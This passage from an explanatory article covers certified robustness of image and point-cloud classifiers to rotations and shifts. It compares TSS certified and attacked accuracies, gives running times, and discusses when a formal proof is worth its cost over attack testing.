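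1. Rotate x′ to bring it as close to x as possible. The label stays the same, because the classifier ignores rotation.
2. If the rotated cloud is within r of x, the certificate covers it, so it has the same label as x.
3. So x′ also has the same label as x, however far apart the two were before the rotation.

The same argument works for shifts. If all 1,000 points of a scan move by 0.1 in the same direction, the ordinary distance between the original and shifted scans is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. After subtracting the average movement, the distance is zero. The smoothed classifier keeps the invariance of the base network as long as the random noise is equally strong in every direction. For shifts, Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that no better certificate is possible from the vote shares and the invariance alone. For rotations, a stronger certificate exists, but the simple argument came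 close to it in practical settings.

Exact invariance is harder to achieve for photographs, because a network working on a pixel grid can be exactly invariant to a 90° rotation but not, with ordinary interpolation, to a 5° one. Singhal and colleagues turn each picture upright before classifying it, which recovers much of the lost accuracy. But this correction is a second rotation, so it doesn't prove the classifier is robust.

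Full invariance can also be more than one wants, as with the handwritten 6 and 9, whereas a certificate can stop at 50°.

### Outside the certified range

A certificate doesn't cover larger angles, but the measured robustness of the *TSS* classifier doesn't collapse there. Li and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained for ±30°, over wider ranges:

| Range | Undefended, attacked | *TSS*, attacked | *TSS*, certified |
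|---|---|---|---|
| ±30° | 21.4% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| ±40° | 8.8% | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| ±50° | 5.0% | 57.8% | 48.2% |
| ±60° | 3.2% | 46.8% | 37.4% |

*TSS* also reports accuracy under disturbances that no certificate covered, such as snow, frost and motion blur, at the highest severity. The classifiers tested were built to certify a mixture of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast. On CIFAR-10 their average accuracy over 19 disturbances was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for the undefended network and 65.5% for AugMix, a training method designed for such disturbances. On ImageNet AugMix was the most accurate at 25.7%, compared with 21.9% for the *TSS* classifiers and 18.3% for the undefended network.

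Some losses don't show in the averages. Under the most severe brightness change, the *TSS* classifier scored 35.8% on ImageNet and the undefended network scored 56.8%. *TSS* could certify robustness to brightness changes, but the test changes were larger than the certified ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the test changes were too severe, since even people found some of the pictures hard to recognise.

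### Running time and the choice of test

On one mid-range GPU, *TSS* took an average of 141 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image for rotations within ±30° and 2,358 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. At that rate, certifying the 500 ImageNet test photographs takes nearly two weeks. This certification runs only once, before deployment, although the smoothed classifier still needs votes for every prediction. DistSPT's individual guarantee requires repeating the long calculation for each picture received.

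An attack test that rotates a picture to every tenth of a degree from −30° to 30° takes 601 runs of an ordinary network, which a GPU can finish in seconds. It makes sense to run this test first, because any failure it finds is certain, and a network that fails often can be ruled out without a verifier.

For sorting holiday photographs, the attack test is probably enough, because nobody is choosing angles to defeat the system. A network with BaseSPT's voting or good rotation training is likely to label more pictures correctly than a certified one. If speed also matters, rotation training is the better choice, since BaseSPT needs 1,000 runs per prediction.

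A proof is worth the loss in measured robustness when one undetected failure would be serious, or when an attacker can search longer than the tester did. If only one angle varies, the tester can search almost as finely as anyone, so a proof adds only the very small gaps between tested angles. If six camera coordinates vary, testing ten settings of each takes a million images and still leaves most of the space unexplored. But proofs are also weakest in this case and can cover only small ranges.

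An individual guarantee is also useful when the system can pass doubtful pictures to a person. A landing system, for example, could act on certified labels and leave the other pictures to the pilot. With a certified accuracy of 60%, the pilot would check at most 40% of the pictures. That may be acceptable on an approach with many frames, but it is useless if every frame matters. Distributional methods, including *TSS* and Super-DeepG, cannot sort incoming pictures this way.

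For a safety case, the developer should report certified and attacked accuracy for the same classifier, images and range, along with clean accuracy. If certified accuracy is 63.6% and attacked accuracy is 69.2%, a better proof can raise the certified figure by at most 5.6 points, and anyone who needs 80% has to improve the classifier. If the figures are 0% and 70%, the developer should first try a tighter verifier or shorter intervals. The developer should also report the attacked accuracy of the best uncertified alternative, because without it a regulator cannot tell how much measured robustness the developer gave up for the guarantee.
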